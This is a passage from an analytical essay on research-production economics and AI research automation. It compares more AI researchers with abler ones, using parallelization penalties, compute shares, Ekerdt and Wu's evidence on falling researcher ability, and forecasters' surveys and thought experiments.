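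An estimate of μ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how h was measured. If h is the number of ordinary researchers that an able one replaces, the penalty applies to ability by definition, because ability is measured as headcount. If h is the resulting pace of progress, the penalty doesn't apply, also by definition. Someone who claims that an AI system does the work of ten engineers is measuring it in headcount, so the ten belongs inside the term raised to λ. But if someone reports that a laboratory progresses ten times as fast with the system, that figure already includes the penalty, and applying λ again would count it twice.

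μ can be informative only if ability is measured independently of how the group performs. One such measure is what a researcher achieves alone. Test scores are another, but most tests have no meaningful zero, so we can't say that a score of 160 represents twice the ability of a score of 80.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids this difficulty by estimating how much each extra point on a capability index raises research productivity. The index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. Its model separates the effect of AI capability on research from that of human research labour. The paper calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. A rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though the paper finds evidence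 that the figure has been rising. Ten extra points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9 percent each, and about four times as productive at 15 percent.

The same question about units applies to the 9 percent figure. Engineers who each get 9 percent more done might be like a 9 percent larger workforce. In that case, part of the gain would go to duplicated work, and research would speed up by less than 9 percent.

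Some conclusions don't depend on the unit used to measure ability. Acceleration in that model depends on a loop in which better algorithms raise AI capability, and higher capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the two effects. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles ability, an exponent of one, and that μ is 0.6, so the product is 0.6. If we measure ability by its square instead, doubling efficiency quadruples measured ability, so the first exponent rises to two, but μ falls to 0.3 and the product is still 0.6. Under the idea production function, progress accelerates if the product exceeds β, whatever the unit.

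So we can study whether AI improvements feed on themselves without deciding what "twice as able" means, as long as we use the same measure in both steps. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about the level of technology, which also has no natural unit. He can identify some of his exponents only as ratios to each other. But comparing better researchers with more researchers requires a value for μ relative to λ, and finding that value requires choosing a measure of ability.

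### The separate discount for computing power

Extra researchers have to share the same chips, so the labour share α discounts their contribution separately from λ. A gain in ability could be subject to either discount, both or neither.

Suppose α and λ are both 0.5. Running four times as many copies of an AI system on a fixed supply of compute for experiments then makes progress 4^0.25, or about 1.41, times as fast. A fourfold gain in ability has the same effect if both discounts apply to it. If only α applies, progress is twice as fast, and if neither applies, it is four times as fast. The next table adds the case where only λ applies and shows the results for Forethought's median values.

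| Discounts that apply to ability | Exponent on h | Pace after a fourfold gain, α = λ = 0.5 | Pace after a fourfold gain, α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 | Copies needed to match it, α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both α and λ | α·λ | 1.41 | 1.52 | 4 times as many |
| Only α | α | 2 | 2 | 10 times as many |
| Only λ | λ | 2 | 2.30 | 16 times as many |
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 4 | about 100 times as many |

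Different kinds of ability belong in different rows. If a researcher reasons better but runs the same experiments, α applies because she still has to wait for the chips. If her better reasoning doesn't duplicate anyone else's, λ does not apply, just as it doesn't for a researcher who thinks faster. If a researcher designs experiments that each reveal more, α does not apply, because getting more out of every chip amounts to having more compute. But a large group of researchers like her might still choose many of the same experiments, so λ would apply. Ability avoids both α and λ only if it makes experiments more informative and does not lead researchers to choose the same ones.

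The discount for compute could be larger than in these examples. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the weight of compute in AI research at about two-thirds, so α would be about a third. It estimates that this reduces the effective returns to research about threefold, to below one. A fourfold gain in ability that escaped λ but not α would then make progress 1.6 times as fast. The post suggests giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would measure α directly. Testing whether ability escapes α would also require varying the teams' ability.

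A fixed exponent that fits a doubling of ability may overstate the effect of a hundredfold gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows the effect of AI capability to weaken as other inputs become scarce. If capability is a poor substitute for the computing power used in experiments, each further gain in capability adds less. The paper applies the same reasoning to the compute that runs the AI researchers, and to people if AI systems lack the research taste to do some parts of the work.

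### A ceiling on parallel work

In every form so far, extra researchers add something. With λ at 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell thinks such extrapolations are implausible. In his model, the scarcer of raw research inputs and "parallelization technology" limits effective research. This technology lets researchers divide up the work, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. If it can support P researchers, the research term becomes min(L, P)^λ, where min means the smaller of the two.

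With P at 1,000 and λ at 0.6, going from 500 researchers to 1,000 makes progress 1.52 times as fast, and going from 1,000 to a million makes it no faster. Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute at once. Another example is a simulator accurate enough for the engineers of a robot factory to test many changes at the same time, instead of one after another on the real production line.

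A laboratory could not escape the ceiling by using enough chips to try everything at once. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can be only zero or one, giving 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With current storage, just recording them all would take a structure so large that light would need many times the age of the universe to cross it.

He then asks what happens once AI has automated AI research, so that better software supplies ever more researchers. There are three cases:

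- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

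To get a sense of the sizes in a simplified version, suppose that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the level of software, S, that the ceiling rises as S^p, and that compute for experiments is not a constraint. Suppose also that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25. If p is one or more, the growth rate of software will be 2.2 times its starting value by the time software is ten times as good. If the ceiling limits research throughout, the growth rate at that point will be 1.5 times its starting value when p is 0.7, unchanged when p is about 0.42, and lower when p is smaller than that.

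In Trammell's model, automated research would not necessarily accelerate just because AI algorithms have grown faster than the research inputs behind them. Forecasters often make that inference, but the result also depends on how quickly investment raises the ceiling. If algorithms have grown more slowly than inputs, that would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs.

The ceiling still might not matter. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, there is little historical evidence of how high the ceiling is, and it could be so high that compute or the difficulty of new ideas stops progress first. Switching to AI researchers should also raise it. Systems that could exchange memories directly, instead of writing messages, might raise it further, but they would have to wait just as long for experiments.

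The ceiling also applies only to research, so an economy where robots build more robots could grow quickly even if research stopped accelerating.

Automation also speeds up research in ways other than adding researchers. One is making each AI system more able. Another, which Trammell mentions, is that AI researchers will presumably not leave a leading laboratory to found a competitor, as people do. Some growth models imply that this alone would help a great deal.

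He also treats the variety of AI researchers as affecting research separately from their ability. In the formula for correlated researchers, a lack of variety limits how many independent researchers a group can be equivalent to. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 copies to 200 raises the equivalent only from about nine independent researchers to 9.6, whereas halving the correlation among the original 100 raises it to about 17. More variety therefore raises that limit, whereas greater ability could raise what each researcher contributes.

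### Do abler researchers raise the ceiling?

Suppose that a field can use 1,000 AI researchers at once and a company already runs 10,000. Running more copies adds nothing. With λ at 0.6, the effect of doubling ability depends on what ability does:

| What ability does | Research term | Pace when ability doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as more researchers | min(h·L, P)^λ | No change |
| Raises the ceiling in proportion | min(L, h·P)^λ | 1.52 times as fast |
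| Makes each useful researcher more productive | h·min(L, P)^λ | 2 times as fast |
| Does both of the last two | h·min(L, h·P)^λ | 3.03 times as fast |

In the last three cases, no number of extra copies could match the gain, so the parallel equivalent is infinite. When there is a ceiling, the way the equation treats ability therefore matters more than λ. Once the company has reached the ceiling, a better AI system doesn't help if ability is just another way of supplying research effort; otherwise, it is the only kind of extra AI labour that does.

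Greater ability probably raises the ceiling. Much of what limits parallel work is how well researchers can split a problem into parts that don't overlap, decide who should pursue which direction, and make sense of the results. Abler researchers should do all of this better. They should also be quicker to invent tools that raise the ceiling, such as the factory simulator. Trammell describes raising the ceiling as a research problem like any other, subject to the same constraints, so if greater ability speeds up research in general, it would presumably speed up this part too.

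But ability can't shorten a computation whose steps depend on one another, and if more able researchers all favoured the same direction, there would be room for fewer of them. A system that became much better at writing code but no better at reading other agents' code could reach the ceiling sooner.

Even if ability didn't change the ceiling, continuing gains in ability could change Trammell's third case. In the simplified version, growth stays constant when p is about 0.42 because the rising ceiling exactly offsets the rising difficulty of new ideas. If each useful researcher also kept becoming more productive as software improved, growth would accelerate again, however slowly ability rose. For the third case to hold, ability would also have to stop rising, or the ceiling would have to rise more slowly than it does at that value of p. Trammell says only that parallelization constraints could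 greatly limit the gains from a larger population of AI researchers.

He also proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Giving every group the same amount of time would make it easier to separate these effects from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger AI system would show whether greater ability also increases that size.

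## What growth and innovation statistics can and cannot separate

Economists have tried to estimate λ from patents, research budgets and national productivity in order to explain growth and judge research policy. Few had a reason to compare better researchers with more researchers. Their estimates vary widely, and most of their data don't separate researchers' ability from their number.

### Estimates of the penalty

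Charles Jones and his fellow economist John Williams studied duplication to find out whether companies spend too much or too little on research. When a company hires more researchers, it ignores the harm to rivals whose work it duplicates, so strong duplication could lead companies to spend too much. But companies also ignore the benefits that their ideas bring to later researchers, which leads them to spend too little. *Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) showed how to calculate the best level of spending from the rate of return on research, and concluded that the best level was at least two to four times the actual one. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Jones and Williams, 1999) included duplication in a growth model fitted to company and national data. In that model, companies usually still spent too little, and they overspent only if duplication was extremely strong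 and interest rates were very high.

That answer holds for a wide range of values of λ, so economists had little reason to settle on one value to answer the policy question. They also can't infer λ from a rate of return alone, because that rate combines the immediate loss from duplication with the later benefits to other researchers.

Other economists have estimated the exponent directly, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists their results. Hall and colleagues (1988) and Kortum (1992 and 1993) estimated how American patents respond to research effort. Porter and Stern (2000), Gong and colleagues (2004), and Abdih and Joutz (2006) also estimated φ, the exponent on existing knowledge, which equals 1 − β.

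| Study | Where | Exponent on research effort (λ) | Exponent on existing knowledge (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | United States | 0.16 to 0.34 | – |
| Kortum | United States | 0.12 to 0.30 | – |
| Porter and Stern | Rich countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 1.19 |
| Gong and colleagues | United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| Abdih and Joutz | International | 0.21 | 1.44 |

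An exponent of 0.3 means that doubling research effort produces 23 percent more patents. Forethought's median of 0.6 lies inside only one of these ranges. Porter and Stern's estimates run from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on what else they include in the equation. A pooled analysis of many such studies by Sequeira and Neves, cited in Epoch AI's survey of methods, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), also found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

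These lower numbers may be too unreliable to replace 0.6. Abdih and Joutz's estimate of φ, 1.44, is well above one, the upper limit implied by twentieth-century growth. Knowledge and research effort both rise smoothly over time, which makes their effects hard to separate, so a regression that gets φ this wrong may well get λ wrong too.

A change in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Erdil and colleagues point out that using patents to measure research effort pushes the estimate of λ towards zero.

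Estimates from individual companies also measure something slightly different from the λ of a whole field. If a company doubles its research and wins patents that its rivals would otherwise have won, its patents rise by more than the field's. Only a field-wide estimate would include that duplication. But a company may run out of good projects in its own line of business long before its field does.

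Research spending also mixes ability with headcount. A company that spends 10 percent more might hire 10 percent more researchers of the same kind, or it might replace some of its researchers with better, more expensive ones. The two changes look the same in its accounts, so the exponent on spending is an average of the effects of number and ability, weighted by how companies spent the money.

### Why long-run growth gives only a ratio

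Data on whole economies or technologies avoid the problem of companies taking patents from each other, but they rarely reveal λ. In the idea production function, technology grows at the rate a·L^λ·S^(−β). If technology and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates for a long time, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. This means λ·g_L = β·g_S, where g_L and g_S are the growth rates of researchers and technology, so the growth rates give only the ratio λ/β = g_S/g_L.

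Erdil and colleagues call this ratio r, the returns to research effort. The simplest way they describe to estimate it is to divide one growth rate by the other. Forethought bases its forecast on an r of 1.4 for computer vision, which does not include a separate value for λ.

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, so that r is 0.5. The next table shows three pairs of exponents that fit this history exactly, and what each pair predicts if the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at 4 percent a year.

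| λ | β | Growth rate just after the doubling | Years until half of the jump has faded | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.0% | 10 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0% | 21 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5% | 50 | 41% |

Technology ends up 41 percent above its old path in every case, because the eventual gain depends only on r. The cases differ only in how quickly the gain arrives. An economist could tell them apart after a sudden change in the number of researchers, but research workforces usually grow smoothly and productivity growth is erratic from year to year. Estimates made under these conditions can be badly wrong. Jones, for example, rejected his own estimate of 4.5 from American data.

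Forecasters can often use r alone to judge whether AI progress would eventually accelerate, but comparing more researchers with better ones requires knowing λ itself. In the example, doubling ability outside the exponent is equivalent to having twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and ten times as many if λ is 0.3, and the historical record is consistent with both values.

More sophisticated statistics help less than one might hope. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain past progress better than assuming effort has no effect (λ = 0). Often none of the available measures passes this test, probably because the measures are poor or the record of progress is too noisy, not because research is useless. For example, Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved fairly steadily from 2013 to 2024 except for one large jump in 2020, when its developers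 introduced neural networks. A record like that gives little information about how progress would have changed with twice as many developers.

It is also often unclear whose work to count. A study of chess programs could count only the people who work on the best ones, or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes the returns to research look lower. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues faced this problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the best-known study of falling research productivity. They wanted to include the price of light, but could not construct a single series covering the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had lowered it.

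The data on AI have the same limits. In their 2025 call for experiments, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that software efficiency for language models had been growing by 1.1 log units a year. Over the same period, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log units a year and its computing power by 1.3. With a weight of about two-thirds on computing power, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by research input growth gives an r of about 0.95. The calculation ignores ideas from universities and other companies, which the Epoch researchers think would probably raise r if included. It also counts every employee equally, so hiring unusually good people looks the same as hiring average ones.

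### What dividing by wages does

Bloom and colleagues divided total research spending by the average wage of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and called the result the "effective number of researchers". By this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If the average wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $1 million on researchers counts as ten, whether it employs ten people at $100,000 each or five at $200,000 each.

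In effect, a researcher who earns twice as much counts as two. This assumes that pay is proportional to how much research a person does, although pay also depends on bargaining power and on how badly competitors want to hire them. Spending on equipment also counts as extra researchers. Because λ applies to the whole count, the method assumes that the same exponent applies to ability and to the number of researchers, so an estimate of λ from such a series can't be used to test that assumption.

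Dividing research spending by the average wage also fails to adjust for changes in researchers' average ability. Suppose a country has 100 researchers who each earn $50,000. Decades later it has 600, who are on average half as able, and employers pay four times as much as before for the same ability. The average researcher then earns $100,000, and total spending is $60 million. Dividing by the average wage gives 600 researchers, which is just the headcount. The right divisor is $200,000, the later wage of a researcher as able as the original 100, and it gives the equivalent of 300 such researchers.

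The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu make this criticism. Finding the right divisor requires knowing how average ability has changed, which the wage was supposed to show. Their count of researchers, which isn't adjusted for ability, has grown about as fast as Bloom and colleagues' effective number. We would expect this if falling ability lowered graduates' wages and the number of effective researchers per head by similar proportions.

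### Falling ability among researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, try to measure the change in ability directly. They combine American census data with the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work. They define researchers as scientists and engineers whose main activity is research or development. By this definition, the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

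In the model, people first decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. Each person has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, plus separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. If the most able people go to college first, a large expansion of college brings in graduates who are less able on average. Graduates rose from about 10 percent of workers in 1960 to 37 percent in 2017. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, so the research workforce grew only because there were so many more graduates.

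Nobody observes ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings in two ways. First, they look at the spread of pay, because graduates' earnings should become more unequal if colleges admit people from further down the range of ability. Earnings did become more unequal. Second, they look at people who change careers, assuming that these people were already close to choosing the other career. Researchers who left for other work earned about 8 percent less than researchers who stayed, and graduates who moved into research earned almost 20 percent more than those who remained in other jobs. Research therefore seems to attract able graduates, and the researchers close to leaving seem weaker than the average researcher.

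Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because of the expansion of college. Six times as many researchers, each about half as able, amount to about three times as much research labour. In a July supplement with updated data, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* concludes in its revised abstract that after adjusting for ability, the decline in research productivity is half as large as earlier studies had found.

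Some independent evidence points in the same direction. The supplement compares two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test. People who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later generation than in the earlier one, while everyone else's scores hardly changed. Ekerdt and Wu also found that, among patents from the same year, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They acknowledge that newer inventors may have less experience or may need to learn more before they can contribute. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002.

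The size of the fall in ability is less certain than its direction. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the entire increase in graduates' pay inequality comes from changes in who goes to college. If technology or changes in pay-setting also made earnings more unequal, they have overestimated the fall. They also hold the distribution of talent in the population fixed, so their estimate leaves out any improvement from better schooling or training. If they attribute all the differences between foreign-born and American-born researchers to ability, the fall since 1970 shrinks from 37.6 to 31.7 percent, although they consider that assumption extreme.

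Ekerdt and Wu treat the decline in researchers' average ability as separate from λ. Average ability falls as a larger share of the workforce enters research, so the decline stops once that share levels off. The penalty in λ depends on the number of researchers and continues for as long as that number grows. If a country's population doubled and the same share of people became researchers, average ability would stay the same, but researchers would duplicate more of each other's work. An estimate of λ fitted to headcounts from a period when both the share and the number were rising combines the two effects.

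### What thinner talent implies for AI

Ekerdt and Wu's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a measured penalty could come from lower average talent. If six times as many researchers supply only 3.06 times as much labour, labour rises as the number of researchers to the power 0.62. Someone who looked only at headcounts over this period would then estimate λ at 0.62 even if there were no duplication and the true λ was one. If the true λ was 0.6, they would estimate 0.37.

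The match between 0.62 and the forecasters' 0.6 is a coincidence, since nobody derived the 0.6 from these headcounts. But it shows that falling ability is large enough to account for a penalty of the usual size. Copies of an AI system avoid this part of the penalty, and a company that runs them on its own chips also avoids the rising wages that come with hiring more people. When many companies try to hire more researchers at once, part of their extra spending goes to higher pay for people already in the field, and Erdil and colleagues note that doubling the budget may then buy less than twice the research.

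In the extreme case where the 0.6 came entirely from headcounts like these, removing the effect of lower average talent would raise λ to about 0.96. The next table shows how this changes the value of more copies and of better copies, leaving out computing power.

| Change | Pace with λ = 0.6 | Pace with λ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many copies | 16 times as fast | 83 times as fast |
| Tenfold ability, inside the exponent | 4 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
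| Tenfold ability, outside the exponent | 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast |

The correction mainly raises the estimated value of extra copies. It raises the value of a better AI system only if ability is inside the exponent. If ability is outside the exponent and λ is 0.96, a tenfold gain in ability is equivalent to 11 times as many copies, compared with 46 times before the correction. So the more of the historical penalty comes from weak recruits, the less it matters whether ability is inside the exponent, and the weaker the case for preferring better systems to more of them.

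The correction for AI is probably smaller. Spending data already reflect some of the fall in ability, because employers pay weaker recruits less, so a λ estimated from spending needs less adjustment than one estimated from headcounts. Correlated choices among copies of an AI could also add a penalty that human data don't contain. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate also covers all American research, but a fast-growing field such as AI can attract strong people from physics or mathematics, so its recruits may not have become weaker.

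### Ability and headcount rarely move separately

We can't use the fall in researchers' average ability to measure what ability is worth with Ekerdt and Wu's equation for ideas, because the equation adds up everyone's ability and applies λ to the total. With their estimates and a λ of 0.6, the sixfold rise in researchers since 1960 would have made research 2.9 times as fast if ability had not changed. The fall in ability reduces this to 2.0 times if ability is inside the exponent and 1.5 times if it is outside. A slightly higher β could offset this difference, so the growth record is consistent with either placement of ability.

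Pay could provide a more direct test. Suppose a field has many researchers, λ is 0.6, and each person earns what she adds to the pace of research. If ability is inside the exponent, someone twice as able as her colleagues should earn twice as much. If the equation uses average ability outside the exponent, she should earn about 2.7 times as much, because she raises the average as well as the headcount. To tell which is right, an economist would need a measure of ability that does not come from pay and, unlike most test scores, has a meaningful zero.

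Even a good answer would describe only one able person among ordinary colleagues. Economic history contains no clear example of a whole field becoming much more able at once, as would happen with a better AI system. The expansion of Danish doctoral programmes changed both the number and the average ability of their students, as most expansions do. The comparison requires a field that stayed the same size while its members became much more able, or one that grew without its members becoming more able.

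The Epoch AI researchers who called for experiments reached a similar conclusion. They pointed out that most models of an intelligence explosion make AI systems more numerous, while people usually imagine systems getting smarter. They added that unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably achieve little. They had almost no data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones, and could not say whether correcting for ability would raise or lower their estimates. Smarter systems might contribute far more to research than extra copies do, which would raise r. But if the output of research is intelligence itself, that output has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

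## What AI researchers say about better colleagues and more colleagues

Growth statistics contain no clear case of a field whose researchers all became more able at once, but AI researchers can try to imagine one. Forecasters have interviewed or surveyed small groups of people about companies with far more staff, far faster staff, or only excellent staff. The respondents are guessing about companies that have never existed, although many know from daily work how much their colleagues differ in ability.

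### Thirty copies of every employee

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee had taken over the company's work, each working 30 times as fast. The copies were exactly as able as the people they replaced, had their own computing power to run on, and could switch between tasks. Computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. Each researcher estimated how soon the company would make the progress that would otherwise take several years.

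| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speed-up over longer periods, while researcher 4 expected a much smaller one, so they disagreed about whether the benefit of abundant labour fades. The estimates also depended on how the question was phrased. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, puts the average overall speed-up at about five. Multiplying the separate gains that the same researchers expected from fewer bugs, better experiments and so on gives 14.

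The scenario kept ability fixed and changed number and speed together, so the answers concern only their combined effect. Because about half of recent AI progress has come from more computing power for training, Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average to ten to get the effect on software alone. A tenfold speed-up implies a λ of about 0.35 if the labour share α is 0.5, and about 0.69 if α is 0.4. The interviews therefore can't show how strong the parallelization penalty is, even if the five researchers guessed correctly.

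The interview question closest to ability was what the copies would gain by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Two researchers expected the experimental part of a project to go 10 to 15 percent faster, and two others expected it to go two to five times as fast. One of the sceptics said that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as the noise in the data allows. A more optimistic researcher thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that the copies would find more of those few.

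Another researcher expected larger speed-ups once AI systems matched people at setting priorities and planning research, which suggests that extra thinking time can't fully replace judgement. One also warned that extra researchers might slow a project down by creating work for each other, such as code review.

### A company of only the best researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked, in their paraphrase, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. They had expected an answer of about four. The median of the eight answers was 6.25, or 3.25 counting only research taste.

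A real company already employs its best people alongside its median ones, so an all-best staff would speed it up by less than 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that going from an all-median staff to the real one multiplies the pace by the same factor as going from the real staff to an all-best one. That factor is the square root of 6.25, so they use 2.5, with a range of 1.25 to 5.

The halfway point is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If a few excellent people choose the research directions and everyone else carries them out, the real company might already be four times as fast as an all-median one. An all-best staff would speed it up by a factor of only 1.6. If the best people spend most of their time on work that their colleagues could do equally well, more of the 6.25-fold speedup would still be available.

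The forecast also contains estimates for speed and number, which allows a rough comparison. All of them hold computing power for experiments fixed.

| Change to the company | Pace of software progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | Small polls about computing power, adjusted |
| 30 times as many people | 3 times (range 1.5 to 6) | The forecasters' own guess |
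| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 times (range 1.25 to 5) | The survey of eight |
| The AI workers are copies of one another | About 0.25 to 0.95 times | The forecasters' own guess |

People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own time. The median answer in a poll of six AI safety researchers was that a tenfold cut in computing power would reduce their pace to 60 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because research at leading companies needs more computing power. They extended it to 22 percent for a thirtyfold cut, although the formula in their footnote gives 26 percent. Thirty times 22 percent gives the figure for speed, about seven.

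If 30 times as many people triple the pace, the exponent on headcount is about 0.32, close to the 0.3 that an α of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6 give when computing power is fixed. At 0.32, a company would need about 17 times as many people like its current staff to match the 2.5-fold gain from a staff who were all as good as its best. Across the forecasters' range for that gain, the equivalent increase in headcount runs from about 2-fold to nearly 150-fold, so the survey supports a large premium on ability but leaves its size very uncertain.

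These figures also don't show whether the penalty applies to ability. If the eight respondents estimated the pace of a whole company, their answers already include the penalty. But some of them may have answered the easier question of how much more their best colleague gets done than a typical one. The 6.25 would then describe individuals, and if the exponent of 0.3 applies to ability, a company of such people would be only about 1.7 times as fast as an all-median one.

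The loss of variety among researchers could also cancel much of the gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish between raising every researcher to the level of the best, which the survey asked about, and replacing everyone with copies of the best, who would share the same blind spots. The middle of their range for this loss is a factor of about 0.5, which would shrink the 2.5-fold gain to about 1.3-fold if the whole loss counted against the better staff. Some of it should count against the larger number of copies instead, since a company with 30 times as many identical researchers would also lose variety.

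In a separate breakdown, they guessed that having more AI researchers would improve research taste by a factor of 2 to 8, and that having better ones would improve it by a factor of 1.5 to 5. By those guesses, quantity improves research taste at least as much as quality does. They gave the breakdown little weight because it implied that AI would make software progress 417 times as fast, which they thought was too high.

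### Research taste from the median to the top

The AI Futures Project has since replaced that forecast with a new model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group expects that better research taste would be the main driver of any acceleration from software alone. It estimates that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste, the best of a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, meaning they would make 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. The earlier survey's figure of 3.25 is close, but the same group collected both numbers, and it says that many of its model's values are intuitive guesses.

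The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so that factor is about 1.53. A researcher at the 90th percentile would have about 1.7 times the median taste, and one at the 99.9th percentile would have about 2.2 times as much as the one at the 90th. If returns to ability diminished among the best researchers, the second ratio would be smaller.

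The group used a survey with 12 respondents to check whether gains slow near the top of the ability range. It compared the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of a thousand and 0.95 if she is the best of a hundred. The answers show hardly any slowing, but 12 answers could easily miss a moderate slowdown, and the calculation assumes that ability is normally distributed.

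People can rank researchers by percentile without first deciding how much faster a company of them would progress. Unlike the measures of ability in the earlier survey, percentiles therefore give h, the ability term in the research equation, a scale that does not depend on the pace of research. But the scale ends at the best human. If the trend continued that far, a system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, and nobody has ever worked with such a researcher.

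Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the trend probably continues, because human ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top and the best living researcher is unlikely to be exactly at the limit. They speculate that someone among a thousand or a million Earths would have about ten times the taste of the best researcher alive today. The later model implies a smaller gap. If each Earth had one company with 4,000 researchers and 1.53 were the right factor, the best researcher on a thousand Earths would have about twice the taste of the best on one, and the best on a million Earths about three times. A tenfold gap would require a distribution with a heavier tail than the lognormal, and neither survey can distinguish the two.

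### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) invites readers to check their own intuitions against each other, rather than surveying people. The essay describes three companies that each have total computing power equal to 10 million years of work by one H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
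|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future, with a core of about 300 experienced people and many ordinary technology workers. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research. Its 50 years stand for one calendar year of work by AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore side effects of the longer time, such as the chance to do a five-year training run.

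SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth as many staff and none of its best people, so it should achieve much less with the same computing power. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's whole output. AutomatedCorp's advantages over NormalCorp are at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the essay's best guess is 20 times.

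Anyone who accepts the slowdown but doubts the speed-up has to explain why research labour should stop mattering at exactly today's level. The essay uses a hypothetical about aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, a company like NormalCorp would look the way AutomatedCorp looks to us.

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as the staff grows. NormalCorp has five times as many people as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each increase multiplies research labour by about three.

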